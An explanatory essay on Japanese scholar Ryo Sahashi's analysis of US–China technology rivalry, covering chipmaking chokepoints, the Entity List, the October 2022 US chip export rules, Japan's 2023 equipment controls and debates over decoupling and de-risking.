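# Ryo Sahashi on technology decoupling, chip export controls and the US–China semiconductor rivalry

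## Who Ryo Sahashi is and what the chip dispute is about

Ryo Sahashi (佐橋亮, born in Tokyo in 1978) is a professor of international relations at the University of Tokyo. He writes on the rivalry between the United States and China, and on the position of Japan, which relies on the American alliance for its defence and on trade with China for much of its prosperity. Much of the rivalry now concerns semiconductors, the chips inside phones, cars, missiles and the data centres that run artificial intelligence. The US government restricts sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, arguing that they strengthen the Chinese armed forces and help China overtake the United States in technology. It tightened the restrictions sharply in October 2022, and Japan, a leading producer of chipmaking machines, introduced its own controls in 2023. The Chinese government has funded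 a domestic chip industry and tightened its own export rules in turn.

### Career and writings

Sahashi received his doctorate from the University of Tokyo in 2009 and taught at Kanagawa University for most of the next decade. He joined Tokyo's Institute for Advanced Studies on Asia in 2019 and became a full professor in 2025, according to the institute's staff page, *佐橋 亮(さはし りょう)*. The US-Japan Foundation's *Forum Contributors* lists books by him, all on diplomacy and regional order, including one from 2015 on US relations with the "two Chinas", Beijing and Taipei, during the Cold War.

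Sahashi sits on the Japanese foreign ministry's Advisory Board for Promoting Science and Technology Diplomacy and leads research on the United States at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, a foreign-policy institute in Tokyo, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Ryo Sahashi*. He is also a nonresident scholar at Carnegie, a research institute in Washington, and a visiting fellow at the policy institute of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. These roles give him regular contact with officials who write Japanese policy and with companies that stand to lose Chinese customers.

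Sahashi is a scholar of international politics, not a specialist in chips or AI. He relies mostly on official documents, speeches and what policymakers tell him. For one project, he and Ayumi Teraoka interviewed more than two dozen Japanese officials and politicians about defence policy. For the details of US trade law, he uses other people's articles. Readers who want the technical side of the chip rules usually go to Kazuto Suzuki, a University of Tokyo colleague with whom Sahashi edited a 2022 volume on Biden's foreign policy. Sahashi is more useful on why governments impose controls and how allies react to them than on whether a given performance limit for a chip is set at the right level.

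Six texts contain most of the argument, and their dates matter because the rules changed so quickly. The earliest is a journal article, Sahashi (2020), *Japan's strategy amid US–China confrontation*, which he completed in the last months of Donald Trump's first term. His book on the rivalry followed in 2021. The fullest treatment of economic measures is a chapter in Japanese, *米中経済対立とバイデン政権* ("US–China economic conflict and the Biden administration"). He wrote it in spring 2022 and updated it only lightly afterwards, so it predates the October 2022 rules. He gave a talk in New York on 5 September 2025, which the U.S.-Asia Law Institute published in edited excerpts as *Talking Points*. His slides for a January 2026 briefing in Tokyo, *The World in 2026*, give conclusions with little of the reasoning. The latest text is a Carnegie article from August 2026, *The Two Logics Driving Japan's Security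 Policy*, which is about defence and the alliance. It mentions economic security only in passing and does not discuss chips.

Shorter pieces fill some of the gaps. The column *U.S. Sense of Distance from China*, for example, explains why Biden's officials kept talking to Beijing while competing with it. But Sahashi does not analyse the October 2022 rules or Japan's 2023 controls in any detail in any of the six, so readers have to infer his view of them from his general argument.

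### How an advanced chip is made

A chip is a small piece of silicon that holds microscopic switches called transistors, billions of them in advanced chips. Engineers at companies such as Nvidia and AMD first design the circuits, using specialised software that is mostly American. These companies own no chip factories, so they send the finished design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The largest foundry company is TSMC of Taiwan.

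The foundry starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon. The two biggest wafer suppliers are Japanese. One machine lays a thin film over the wafer and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects a shrunken image of the circuit pattern onto the coating. Chemicals wash away the parts of the coating that the pattern marks out, and an etching machine cuts the same pattern into the film below. Other machines clean off the debris and implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts electricity. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times over several months, building up the chips in layers. Workers and machines then test the chips, cut them apart and seal them in protective packages.

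A chip can't be made unless every one of these steps works, and several of them depend on very few suppliers. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make most of the advanced machines. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Japanese firms are strong in both the chemicals and the wafers. The factories are mostly in Taiwan and South Korea.

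That last concentration is fairly new. Akabane (2026), in *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry*, traces it to a change in how companies organised the work. Until the 1980s the typical chipmaker did everything itself, from design to testing. Japanese companies excelled at this and held about half the world market in one kind of memory chip. TSMC, founded in 1987, offered to do only the manufacturing. By pooling orders from designers all over the world, it and other foundries could keep paying for increasingly expensive equipment. Japanese firms kept the old model and fell behind. Chip generations are labelled in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. Japan's production of logic chips, the kind that computes, stalled at 40 nanometres, which Akabane equates with the standard of about 2010. According to Japanese government figures for 2023, Taiwan, South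 Korea and the United States share the entire market at 10 nanometres and below. But Japanese makers of equipment and materials stayed competitive throughout, so Japan can still stop others from making advanced chips even though it cannot make them itself.

Such a stage, where so few firms or countries operate that they can cut off everyone else, is usually called a chokepoint. Sahashi focuses on geography. He writes that American companies remained at the centre of the industry but handed more and more of their manufacturing to contractors, and production moved to a region where two wars are possible, one across the Taiwan Strait and one on the Korean peninsula. He says the danger became widely appreciated only in the few years before 2022.

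A war over Taiwan would interrupt the supply of chips to everyone, including the country that started it, whereas an export control is selective. A government orders its own companies to stop selling to certain customers but lets them keep selling to others. China can do this too. Akabane recalls that it suspended exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products require, after a 2010 collision near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. Japanese officials concluded that a trading partner could use its supply of materials to apply diplomatic pressure.

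### Export controls, the Entity List and economic security

Export controls are rules that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. They most affect "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications, and advanced chips are a clear example. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers them, currently under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Getting in Step with Washington's China Strategy* notes that Biden's officials kept using this and other Trump-era measures.

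The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence. Sahashi follows its growth through 2021, when the department added seven Chinese supercomputing companies and organisations in April, fourteen surveillance-technology firms in July and eight quantum-computing companies in November. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, called the list a powerful tool and promised to use it to the full. Listed companies can still receive US goods, though. Sahashi points to a *Wall Street Journal* report of October 2021 that American officials had granted about $100 billion in licences to suppliers of two listed Chinese companies, the telecoms maker Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The harm to listed companies therefore depends on how freely officials grant licences, which they can change without changing the list.

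Most advanced chips are made in Asia, so both tools would leave a large gap if they applied only within the United States. The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by extending US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software. Suppose a Taiwanese foundry uses American machines to make a chip, designed with American software, for a Chinese company on the Entity List. Where the rule applies, the foundry needs a US licence before shipping the chip, even if no part of it has ever been in the United States. The rule has a very wide reach because practically every advanced factory uses American tools. Sahashi does not explain how the rule works, but he describes the general practice behind it. He attributes American power to the dollar, the size of the US market, and a readiness to apply US law beyond US territory and impose sanctions without hesitation.

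Japan calls these issues economic security, meaning the use and protection of trade, technology and supply chains for national security. Akabane traces the concern to the oil crises of the 1970s, and the rivalry between Washington and Beijing turned it into a national strategy. In 2020 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party gave it two aims. "Strategic autonomy" is the ability to keep the economy running under outside pressure. "Strategic indispensability" means holding technologies that other countries cannot do without, and the standard example is Japan's chipmaking equipment and materials. An Economic Security Promotion Act followed in May 2022, covering supplies of critical materials, the safety of infrastructure, support for advanced technology, and secrecy for sensitive patents.

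Sahashi observes in the 2022 chapter that Americans, unlike the Japanese, rarely treat "economic security" as a separate part of their China policy. They more often list four instruments of national power: diplomacy, information, military force and the economy (DIME). Some writers add finance, intelligence and law enforcement. In this scheme, export controls are one more means of dealing with a rival, alongside military force and diplomacy, and have been since at least the Cold War.

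To a Japanese official, "economic security" means a policy field with its own statute and limits. The American scheme has no such limits, because its controls serve whatever the wider contest seems to require at the time. Sahashi uses the Japanese category even when discussing American policy. In New York in 2025, he said that the United States had begun to "relax economic security" towards China, meaning that it was letting more chips through.

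### The 2021 book and the end of engagement

If the controls follow the state of the rivalry, understanding them requires knowing how the US government came to treat China as a rival. Sahashi's 2021 book, 米中対立 (English title *US–China Rivalry: A Shift of American Strategy and Divided Worlds*), addresses that question. He had already worked out an answer in his December 2018 essay *Keeping the Lid on US-China Trade Tensions*. The book probably makes the same argument, judging from its title and his shorter pieces.

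He wrote there that American policy from 1972 was one of engagement. It rested on the expectations that a stronger China, properly managed, would benefit the international order and that its political system would eventually resemble Western ones. These hopes faded during Barack Obama's second term, especially after 2014, and were gone by the spring of 2018. In Sahashi's account, Trump was only part of the cause, as several groups with quite different complaints also turned against engagement. Economic nationalists in the White House used security experts' assessments in a report on how China acquires foreign technology, and the security experts used the trade dispute to press their own case. In Congress, members of both parties protested when the administration lifted a ban on American sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. News of the camps for Uighurs in Xinjiang angered others, and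 worry about losing the lead in AI, quantum computing and 5G mobile networks had been growing since late 2017.

The underlying change was in judgements of how much time the United States had. Many experts in the Obama years believed that China was still far from being able to threaten American supremacy, so there was time to try diplomacy first. By 2018 the prevailing view was that waiting was too dangerous. This seems the most valuable part of the explanation for chips, since technology controls are above all a way to gain time.

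Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, the defence ministry's research arm, gives a similar outline but dates the break to the administration that took office in 2017. Sahashi's earlier starting point better explains why so little changed when Biden arrived, because the coalition against engagement was wider than one president's circle. But the coalition had no agreed aim. Sahashi called it "an alliance of convenience" and could find no endgame in the policy. It was unclear whether Beijing could satisfy Washington by buying more American goods or would have to change its political system.

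Sahashi's attitude to China has hardened. In 2018 he wanted Japan to urge the Americans not to give up hope of change in China. In 2025 he described the old hope of Chinese democratisation as "just an illusion" and called the American change of course understandable. He has not drawn the same lesson for Japan. He argued in 2020 that Japanese governments supported China's growth because they judged that a developed and stable China was in Japan's own interest. That reason can still hold if China stays authoritarian, though China's conduct at sea and towards its neighbours can weaken it.

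"Divided worlds" is harder to pin down. The Japanese phrase, 分断される世界, literally means "a world being divided", which suggests a process more than two finished camps. Sahashi uses the same verb in the 2022 chapter when he predicts that the American and Chinese economic spheres will slowly divide. He attributes this to each government's efforts to depend less on the other, get ahead in technology and win over third countries. In January 2026 he spoke instead of a world "with the United States" and a world "without the United States". That distinction is about whether America still takes part in a common order at all. He drew it a year into Trump's second term, so it isn't evidence of what a 2021 book meant.

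## Decoupling, partial decoupling and de-risking

Sahashi's prediction that the American and Chinese economic spheres will slowly divide could mean anything from a ban on a few kinds of chip to the end of trade between the two countries. Decoupling is the deliberate cutting of economic and technological ties. Complete decoupling covers the whole economy, as in the early Cold War, when the United States embargoed all trade with China. Partial decoupling covers only chosen sectors. A government might ban sales of advanced chips but leave trade in soybeans and shoes alone. De-risking means reducing dangerous dependence on a country while keeping the rest of the relationship, for instance by finding a second supplier for a mineral that comes almost entirely from China.

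Partial decoupling and de-risking both leave most trade alone, but they have different purposes. Partial decoupling is meant to keep certain goods from China, as a chip ban does, and does nothing to make the banning country's own supplies safer. De-risking is meant to protect those supplies, for example by finding a second source of rare earths, which costs China only some sales. In practice, governments do both and call it all de-risking. Chang Sichun and Li Qingru (2023), two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, count export controls and investment limits among the West's "de-risking" measures, along with the search for new suppliers of minerals, chips and batteries.

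Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made the term "de-risking" popular in a speech on 30 March 2023, shortly before she visited China. She criticised Beijing on many points, including its closeness to Russia and its economic pressure on Lithuania, but she wanted to keep talking to it and offered de-risking as an alternative to decoupling. The G7 adopted the idea at its Hiroshima summit that May. According to NLI Research Institute (2023), a Japanese research firm, the EU led the drafting and the Americans moved towards its wording to get an agreement.

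Kazuto Suzuki doubts that "de-risking", a term chosen for diplomatic convenience, is much use in analysis. In *Japanese Economic Security as "Derisking"*, Suzuki (2023) objects that it leaves open which risks governments should reduce and how. He tries to fix this with a distinction from the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. Sensitivity is how hard a disruption hits a country, and vulnerability is how difficult the country finds it to recover. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many countries were very sensitive to a shortage of Chinese masks but not very vulnerable, because factories elsewhere could soon make more. Japan was both sensitive and vulnerable when rare-earth supplies stopped in 2010, and Suzuki would concentrate on goods of that kind. Officials may not know which goods these are, because companies keep their suppliers' names from competitors, so governments fall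 back on crude figures such as China's share of the world market.

Sahashi does not seem to use the term "de-risking" (デリスキング). The 2020 article and the 2022 chapter predate von der Leyen's speech, but the word is also missing from his New York talk of September 2025, his January 2026 slides and two published discussions he took part in during 2025 and 2026. He often writes of division (分断) in Japanese, and in English of decoupling, which can be "perfect" or "partial". One of the principles for Japan in the January 2026 slides is to secure critical goods so that economic coercion can't threaten their supply. This fits the definition of de-risking above, though applying the label is an inference.

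### A slow, partial separation

Sahashi begins his argument in the 2022 chapter with the pursuit of technological superiority, which he puts at the root of the US–China economic conflict. Tariffs got most of the attention in Trump's first term, but Sahashi thought the trade war was quietly ending under Biden, who didn't need a quick deal to show voters. The tariffs stayed, and restrictions on technology kept growing. Sahashi accepts that Biden's emphasis on human rights was partly sincere and that some people see the rivalry as ideological, but he suspects that officials sometimes used human rights as grounds for keeping important technologies from China. Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said openly in September 2021 that the United States should work with Europe to slow China's rate of innovation.

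If Sahashi is right about the root of the conflict, it is hard to settle. Governments can end a quarrel over tariffs by lowering them, but there is no similar concession when each side wants to be ahead. He adds that each government fears the other's power and distrusts its intentions, so each wants to be self-reliant. Both are attempting this only in the fields that will matter most in future. He remarks that their policies had come to look so alike, with subsidies and state-led research on both sides, that the two governments might have been learning from each other.

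Sahashi finds a similar idea in American strategic writing. In 2019 Charles Boustany, a former congressman, and Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton, proposed "partial disengagement" from China. They wanted the United States to stop research results from leaking, invest in innovation and coordinate with allies. Sahashi judges that later American policy was consistent with this. He also cites James Mulvenon, a specialist on Chinese technology transfer, who pointed out that supposedly global supply chains depended heavily on a few places, such as Chinese assembly plants and Taiwanese chip factories. These writers want security to count in decisions about where to build factories, which companies had made on cost alone. Sahashi doesn't think anyone in this camp imagines separating the two economies in every industry. He expects governments to keep choosing measures for the areas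 where they want a technological lead or secure communications.

In Sahashi's account, diplomacy does not change this course. Biden's officials spoke of "three Cs" in the relationship with China: confrontation, competition and cooperation. He argues that they used talks to control confrontation and to make cooperation possible on global problems, but not to ease competition. The events of November 2021 support his argument, when Biden and Xi Jinping held an online summit and the Commerce Department added the quantum-computing companies to the Entity List.

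The cost of leaving China slows the separation. Nike was moving some shoe production from China to Vietnam and Indonesia, but many companies stayed for the infrastructure, the clusters of suppliers and the ease of moving workers. Tesla depended so heavily on its Chinese production that it could not easily leave. American banks wanted rich Chinese clients. Sahashi notes that trade and investment in non-sensitive technologies were growing at the time, and they remained large afterwards. Guo (2026), in *The Destabilizing Effect of Economic Decoupling*, puts American goods exports to China in 2024 at $143.5 billion and imports from China at about $462 billion.

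A simulation by Japan's Institute of Developing Economies (アジア経済研究所) estimates the cost of a much wider break. It divides the world into a Western camp of 34 countries and territories, an Eastern camp of 16 that includes China and Russia, and a neutral remainder. In the worst case, the two camps face new barriers equivalent to a 100% tariff on trade between them from 2025, and world output in 2030 is 7.9% (about $8.7 trillion) lower than it would otherwise be. Neutral countries in Southeast Asia and South America gain, which gives them little reason to join either side. The result depends on which countries belong to each camp, and no government has proposed barriers on this scale. But it suggests why even officials who want distance from China prefer to limit the break to particular sectors.

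Sahashi therefore concludes that the separation will be gradual and that globalisation will be only partially revised, though a major security event could suddenly speed up the split. A proviso like this is sensible, given Taiwan, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because he gives no rate for the gradual separation and a fast one would also fit if a crisis came first. The forecast does rule out a quick, lasting break without a security crisis. Something close to that began in April 2025, when the two governments raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%, but they cut them sharply in May. Sahashi had not foreseen that a tariff dispute might come so near to stopping trade, though his point about cost would lead one to expect the retreat.

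### Whether only a weaker China would end the conflict

Sahashi writes in the chapter that the United States can find a way out of the conflict only when China's growth slows decisively.

"Growth" probably means more than GDP here. Near the start of the chapter, Sahashi describes American alarm about China's growth, and especially about its gaining the lead in advanced technologies. China could make rapid progress in chips or AI even with a weak economy, and that would do little to reassure Washington. China's economy was sluggish by mid-2026, according to Akio Takahara, a leading Japanese expert on China, and he expected the rivalry to last a long time. If growth means China's progress towards overtaking the United States, the claim follows fairly directly from the rest of the argument, since the fear would end when China stopped catching up. But the claim also assumes that people with this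 fear will go on directing American policy, which Sahashi does not state.

Trump's second term tested the assumption. His officials met their Chinese counterparts repeatedly in 2025, and the two presidents reached an understanding in South Korea that October and met again in Beijing in May 2026. During this period, the United States let Nvidia sell China some of the chips it had restricted, and China had not slowed decisively.

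Sahashi has mostly treated this as a pause. In an August 2025 discussion, *「通商白書 2025」座談会* ("Roundtable on the 2025 Trade White Paper"; Sahashi, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), he said that a hard line against China lay just below the surface among the negotiators and could lead to fierce demands for decoupling if it emerged. He thought the general direction of economic security policy was unlikely to change easily, because the first Trump administration and the Biden administration had built up so many rules. The January 2026 slides tell Japanese readers to prepare for both a US–China "deal" and a sudden turn to confrontation.

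By the summer of 2026 he took the calm more seriously. In a dialogue with Takahara in the diplomacy journal *Gaiko*, Sahashi said the Beijing summit had "pinned" relations in place and that the stability might last longer than people expected. He called Trump the biggest "negotiator" in his administration. But the Commerce Department was keeping its other controls on China, Congress remained hard-line, and Sahashi expected the divisions over China in American politics to outlast Trump. He also recalled an earlier thaw, when Barack Obama's administration at first welcomed China's proposal for a "new type of great power relations" but turned wary in November 2013, when China declared an air defence zone over the East China Sea.

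The evidence fits a pause in the conflict better than an end to it. Most of the controls remain, and so do the people who want more of them. A settlement that survived a change of president while China kept catching up would refute the idea of a pause. Takahara instead expects more friction under the next administration as the gap in power narrows.

However, the bargaining contradicts other parts of the chapter. Sahashi had written that summit diplomacy and competition proceeded separately. In the 2025 roundtable, he said that export controls had become bargaining material, citing those on chips, chip-design software and parts for China's C919 airliner. His earlier account was accurate for Biden's presidency but not for Trump's second term.

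The reason for the American retreat is harder to reconcile with Sahashi's 2022 claim, which treats Chinese strength only as the cause of the conflict. China tightened its controls on rare earths in April 2025 and again in October, and the United States then allowed conditional exports of a more powerful Nvidia chip while China suspended the stricter controls for a year, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry*. The pressure eased because China was strong enough to hurt the United States in return. Chinese strength can therefore also be a reason for Washington to compromise, at least for a while. Sahashi's later comments fit this better than his chapter does. He thought the leaders met in Beijing on fairly equal terms and that China got more out of the meeting.

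### Japan's alliance and its Chinese market

Allies must plan without knowing how long the pause will last. In his New York talk, *US–China Competition and the International Order*, Sahashi said that China still offers economic opportunities to Japan, South Korea, Southeast Asia and even Taiwan, and that there was "no legitimate reason to give up such a big opportunity". He attributed the difference between American and Asian attitudes to geography and each country's reliance on trade with China. He agreed that depending on one country was unwise, and said that Japanese and Korean companies were "not stupid" and were already diversifying.

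Sahashi complained of mixed messages from Washington. Many Americans argue for partial decoupling, but some seriously propose a "perfect" break, and allies "always wonder which voice we have to believe". A Japanese company with Chinese customers can still sell them most of its products under partial decoupling, but loses the market under a perfect break. When the moderator asked whether he was optimistic about finding common ground, Sahashi said no.

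This is a common worry in Tokyo. The Japan Institute of International Affairs, in its *Strategic Outlook 2026*, calls American economic security policy "increasingly difficult for outsiders to comprehend" and mentions the tariffs that Washington imposed on its allies. In his January 2026 slides, Sahashi describes a "double burden", because Washington wants allies both to contribute to the American economy and to follow its economic security policy. At the 2025 roundtable, he worried that Washington might keep holding allies to a high standard while its own rules became more flexible.

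His view of what Japan should protect dates from the 2020 article, where he argues that the American alliance is Japan's most important diplomatic tool, but that the goal is a stable region in which Japan can prosper. Much of that prosperity comes from supplying parts and equipment to factories elsewhere in Asia. Decoupling threatens this business directly because, as he explains in a May 2020 essay, *Japan's Search for Order and Stability*, many Japanese companies make intermediate goods for the production networks from which Washington wanted to push Chinese firms.

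For decades, Japan could easily maintain both its alliance with the United States and good relations with China. The Chinese government had tacitly accepted the alliance when it established diplomatic relations with Japan in 1972, and relations between Washington and Beijing were stable. In 2020, Sahashi expected the new US–China confrontation to last at least another ten years. He thought Japan had too little power to stop it and no intention of standing halfway between the two sides. But he also warned that relying solely on stronger alliances could divide Asia, because most countries outside them do not want to choose sides.

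So he expected Japan to compromise by protecting sensitive technology through measures such as secret patents and security clearances, watching how other developed countries responded to American demands, and continuing "strategically non-sensitive" trade and investment with China. In the article, Sahashi mostly explains what Japanese governments do, but he plainly approves. He recommends much the same approach in the 2026 slides, including a stronger alliance, economic cooperation with the United States as far as the costs are acceptable, more autonomy, and open channels to neighbouring countries.

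### Can the two halves hold together?

Aaron Magunna, a doctoral student at the University of Queensland, thinks in *Why Japan's de-risking response to China is incoherent* that Japan is pursuing two policies at once. Since the rare-earth dispute of 2010, the government has paid companies to move production out of China, but it has also promoted a regional trade agreement that deepens integration with China. The government refused to join China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, then encouraged Japanese firms to take part in projects linked to it. Japan buys fewer cheap goods from China than before, yet its overall trade dependence has grown, most visibly in advanced electronics such as laptops. Magunna thinks this is because security officials and influential businesses want different things and both shape policy.

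Sahashi doesn't answer Magunna, but his 2020 article suggests a reply. A government with two aims will do things that look inconsistent to someone who expects it to have only one. It can join a trade agreement and subsidise a chip factory without contradiction if the agreement covers ordinary goods and the factory reduces a dangerous dependence. Suzuki's distinction strengthens this reply. Total imports from China show how much Japan buys, but the danger depends on how quickly Japan could replace a particular product, so a rise in laptop imports may or may not be a problem.

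That answers the charge of incoherence but leaves the question of who pays. The Japan Times' *Smart economic security* (2022) describes a survey of 100 Japanese firms in which 75% named uncertainty in US–China relations as their greatest risk and 60% said the tensions had already hurt their business. But Suzuki points out that managers can't easily justify a more expensive supplier to shareholders on national security grounds, so the government has to order the change or subsidise it. Sahashi is right that firms diversify on their own, but they will probably stop when it is no longer profitable, which may be well short of what the country needs.

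Coexistence also requires some cooperation from China. Hsiao reported in *Beijing's dual-use controls test Japan's economic security strategy* that Beijing moved in January 2026 to restrict exports of dual-use products to Japan. The move strengthens the case for alternative suppliers and makes it harder to treat the rest of the trade as safe from politics.

A more serious difficulty is that selective separation may not stay selective. Olivier Sueur (2024) argues that talk of "de-risking" hides a race to decouple, in which the United States and China adopt similar restrictions in an escalating sequence and companies increasingly act in advance of the next round. If Washington bans sales of advanced chips to China, for example, Chinese buyers might begin to doubt their supplies of simpler American chips and look for domestic ones, while Beijing restricts a mineral in reply. American manufacturers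 would then treat the mineral as a security problem too, and the list of sensitive goods would grow on both sides although neither government set out to cut all trade. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Toshiya Tsugami, a Japanese analyst of the Chinese economy, warned that China's adoption of its own version of economic security could push decoupling further, and that separating such closely connected economies too abruptly could cause unexpected losses.

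Sahashi described a cycle of action and reaction in 2020, and in the 2022 chapter he warned that American pressure could provoke China to retaliate against foreign companies. His forecast of gradual separation partly relies on this cycle. But the cycle poses a problem for his advice to Japan, which assumes that the boundary around non-sensitive trade will hold.

The events of 2025 support that advice better than anything Sahashi wrote. The United States and China escalated a long way, then both backed down because American manufacturers needed Chinese rare earths and Chinese companies wanted American chips. Takahara observed in the *Gaiko* dialogue that each country needs the other but does not want to depend on it. Both are therefore working to remove the dependence that made them stop, and if they succeed, Japan will have less reason to expect the next escalation to end the same way.

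## Export controls on chips and Japan's decision to join them

Sahashi wants Japan to protect sensitive technology and keep the rest of its trade with China, but the US government strongly influences what counts as sensitive. In the 2022 chapter, Sahashi judged that the change of president in 2021 had altered the style of American policy more than its content. Biden's officials kept the export and investment controls that the Trump administration had rebuilt, and added to them. In December 2021, for instance, the Treasury and Commerce departments announced restrictions on 42 Chinese companies in fields such as drones and supercomputers. Sahashi took Commerce Secretary Raimondo's remark about slowing Chinese innovation as a frank statement of the policy's aim.

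### Human rights listings and the SenseTime case

The US government cited human rights as its reason for adding some companies to the Entity List. Sahashi's examples from 2021 include the 14 surveillance firms added in July and 34 organisations, many of them in AI, added in December. He also includes the seven supercomputing organisations, which seems to be a mistake, since the Commerce Department cited their work for the Chinese military. Such listings led him to suspect that officials were also using human rights to deny China technology, though he concludes that they had both aims.

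The US Commerce Department put SenseTime, a Chinese image recognition company, on the Entity List in October 2019. In December 2021, shortly before SenseTime was due to sell shares in Hong Kong, the Treasury banned Americans from investing in it and said the company had developed face recognition software to identify Uighurs.

The accusation was specific, and the investment ban was a poor way to deny China technology because shareholders only supply money. SenseTime went ahead with its share sale later that month without American buyers. The Entity List entry fits Sahashi's suspicion better. It restricts sales of controlled US goods to the whole company, including for work unconnected with the police, so it held back one of China's leading AI companies. The Treasury also imposed the investment ban through a list of companies in China's "military-industrial complex", although the reason it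 gave was the treatment of Uighurs.

The case therefore suggests that the motives were mixed, but it can't show which was stronger. The question mattered less after October 2022, because the United States then restricted exports of advanced chips to all of China on national security grounds and no longer needed to show anything about a particular buyer's human rights record.

### The October 2022 rules

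The Commerce Department issued the new rules on 7 October 2022. They restricted chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips, because training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together. Officials measured calculating speed by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved, and set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia's A100, a standard AI chip at the time, could do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. It also reached the second limit, a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version with slower connections, and a year later the Commerce Department changed the test so that slower connections no longer exempted a chip.

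For equipment, much depended on the factory that would receive it. Exporters needed a licence for goods bound for a plant in China or Macau that made "advanced" chips. Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi, in *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, give the thresholds:

| Kind of chip | Counts as advanced if |
|---|---|
| Logic (computing) | made at 16/14 nanometres or less, or with transistors that stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat |
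| NAND (storage memory) | it has 128 or more layers |
| DRAM (working memory) | made at a half-pitch, a measure of line spacing, of 18 nanometres or less |

An American cleaning machine could thus need a licence for a factory making processors and none for a factory making simple chips for cars.

The rules also barred American engineers and scientists from helping advanced chip factories in China, according to *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington policy institute. Masayuki Nakano of CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on trade controls, notes in *中国向け半導体製造関連規制強化* (2023) that this covered even the supply of goods that US export law did not otherwise reach. Finally, the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced computing chips and to goods for Chinese supercomputers,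 so a foundry outside the United States could not simply take over the business.

Sahashi had correctly expected Washington to keep adding controls in the fields where it wanted to lead. He identified the application of US law abroad as a source of American power, and noted that Congress wanted broader controls than the administration did. But he treated chips mainly as a supply problem. The chapter's part on semiconductors covers shortages, subsidies and new factories in the United States, and its discussion of export controls is mostly about which Chinese organisations were on the list. He did not foresee a rule covering all of China, with technical thresholds for factories and limits on what American engineers could do.

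He also reported that a senior Commerce official had promised Congress in September 2021 to prioritize consultation with other countries. A year later, Washington acted before asking its allies to follow.

### Japan's list of 23 items

The United States needed cooperation from Japan and the Netherlands because American rules did not cover many of their machines. In January 2023, after talks with both governments, Washington announced that it would work with them on controls. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published a draft on 31 March and took comments until 29 April. It issued the final documents on 23 May, and the controls took effect on 23 July.

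Of the 23 items on the list, 22 are manufacturing equipment: three for cleaning wafers, eleven for depositing films, one for heat treatment, four for lithography and three for etching. The last is a device for inspecting the masks, or pattern plates, used in extreme ultraviolet lithography. Hayakawa and colleagues count it separately because trade statistics put inspection equipment under a different code, while officials and newspapers give the total as 23. About ten Japanese companies needed licences, including Tokyo Electron, the country's leading equipment maker, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China*.

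The regulations do not name China. Exporters need a licence for every destination, but they can use a blanket licence for 42 countries and territories, including Taiwan and South Korea. For about 160 others, including China, they must apply for a licence for each export, and METI may approve the sale if it sees no risk of military use. According to a Reuters report relayed by Verdict, an unnamed Japanese minister thought it was enough to control the goods without singling out a country, and said Japan could not sanction particular countries unless they were directly involved in a conflict.

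Yasutoshi Nishimura, the trade minister, denied that Japan had coordinated the move with the United States and said it was not a ban. He had a point legally, since Japan listed particular machines, while the American rules could cover almost anything bound for an advanced factory. Japanese law also differed, according to CSIS, in that it did not control machines that a buyer in a second country later resold to China, did not stop Japanese engineers living abroad from working for Chinese chipmakers, and gave officials no power to screen Japanese chip investment overseas for security risks.

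The denial of coordination is much less convincing. *日本の新たな半導体輸出規制改正の概要とその影響* (Nakagawa and Zhang, 2023) reports that METI said the controls supplemented the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, but also that it had considered other countries' latest controls on chip equipment. In its public comment, CISTEC (2023) praised METI for a clear list confined to chokepoint items, but said it was "somewhat puzzled" because it had understood the measure as a step in cooperation among like-minded countries, and the official explanation did not quite fit that understanding. In an interview with Ebrahimi in *Japanese Chip Policy in an "Economic National Security" Era*, Kazuto Suzuki called American pressure "a good excuse" for controls on equipment for high-end chips and thought Japan was hiding behind the United States too much.

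Japan left China's name out of the controls, perhaps to avoid angering Beijing, but Chinese officials still took them as a sign that Japan was following the American lead, and accused it of violating trade rules. They protested again in April 2024, when Japan announced plans for further controls, according to TechNode's *China urges Japan to re-evaluate export controls on semiconductors* (2024). In January 2025 METI proposed further tightening controls on testing and measuring equipment, design software, materials and chips. The draft also covered lithography equipment and the coolers that quantum computers need, according to Negishi (2025) in *Japan plans to curb exports of chips and quantum-computing tech*.

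Sahashi does not seem to have commented in print on any of these steps. He would probably approve of the design, since a short list with individual licences roughly fits the compromise he expected of Japan in 2020. This is an inference, though, and it is unclear whether he thinks Tokyo should have been more open about American pressure.

### Japanese exports to China after July 2023

Before the controls took effect, they looked expensive. China and Hong Kong bought $5.8 billion of Japanese chipmaking equipment in 2022, or 30% of Japan's exports of such equipment. In a June 2023 report for the Daiwa Institute of Research, *規制強化が進む日本の経済安全保障政策の影響*, Kishikawa (2023) warned that exports to China might fall even for equipment not on the control list.

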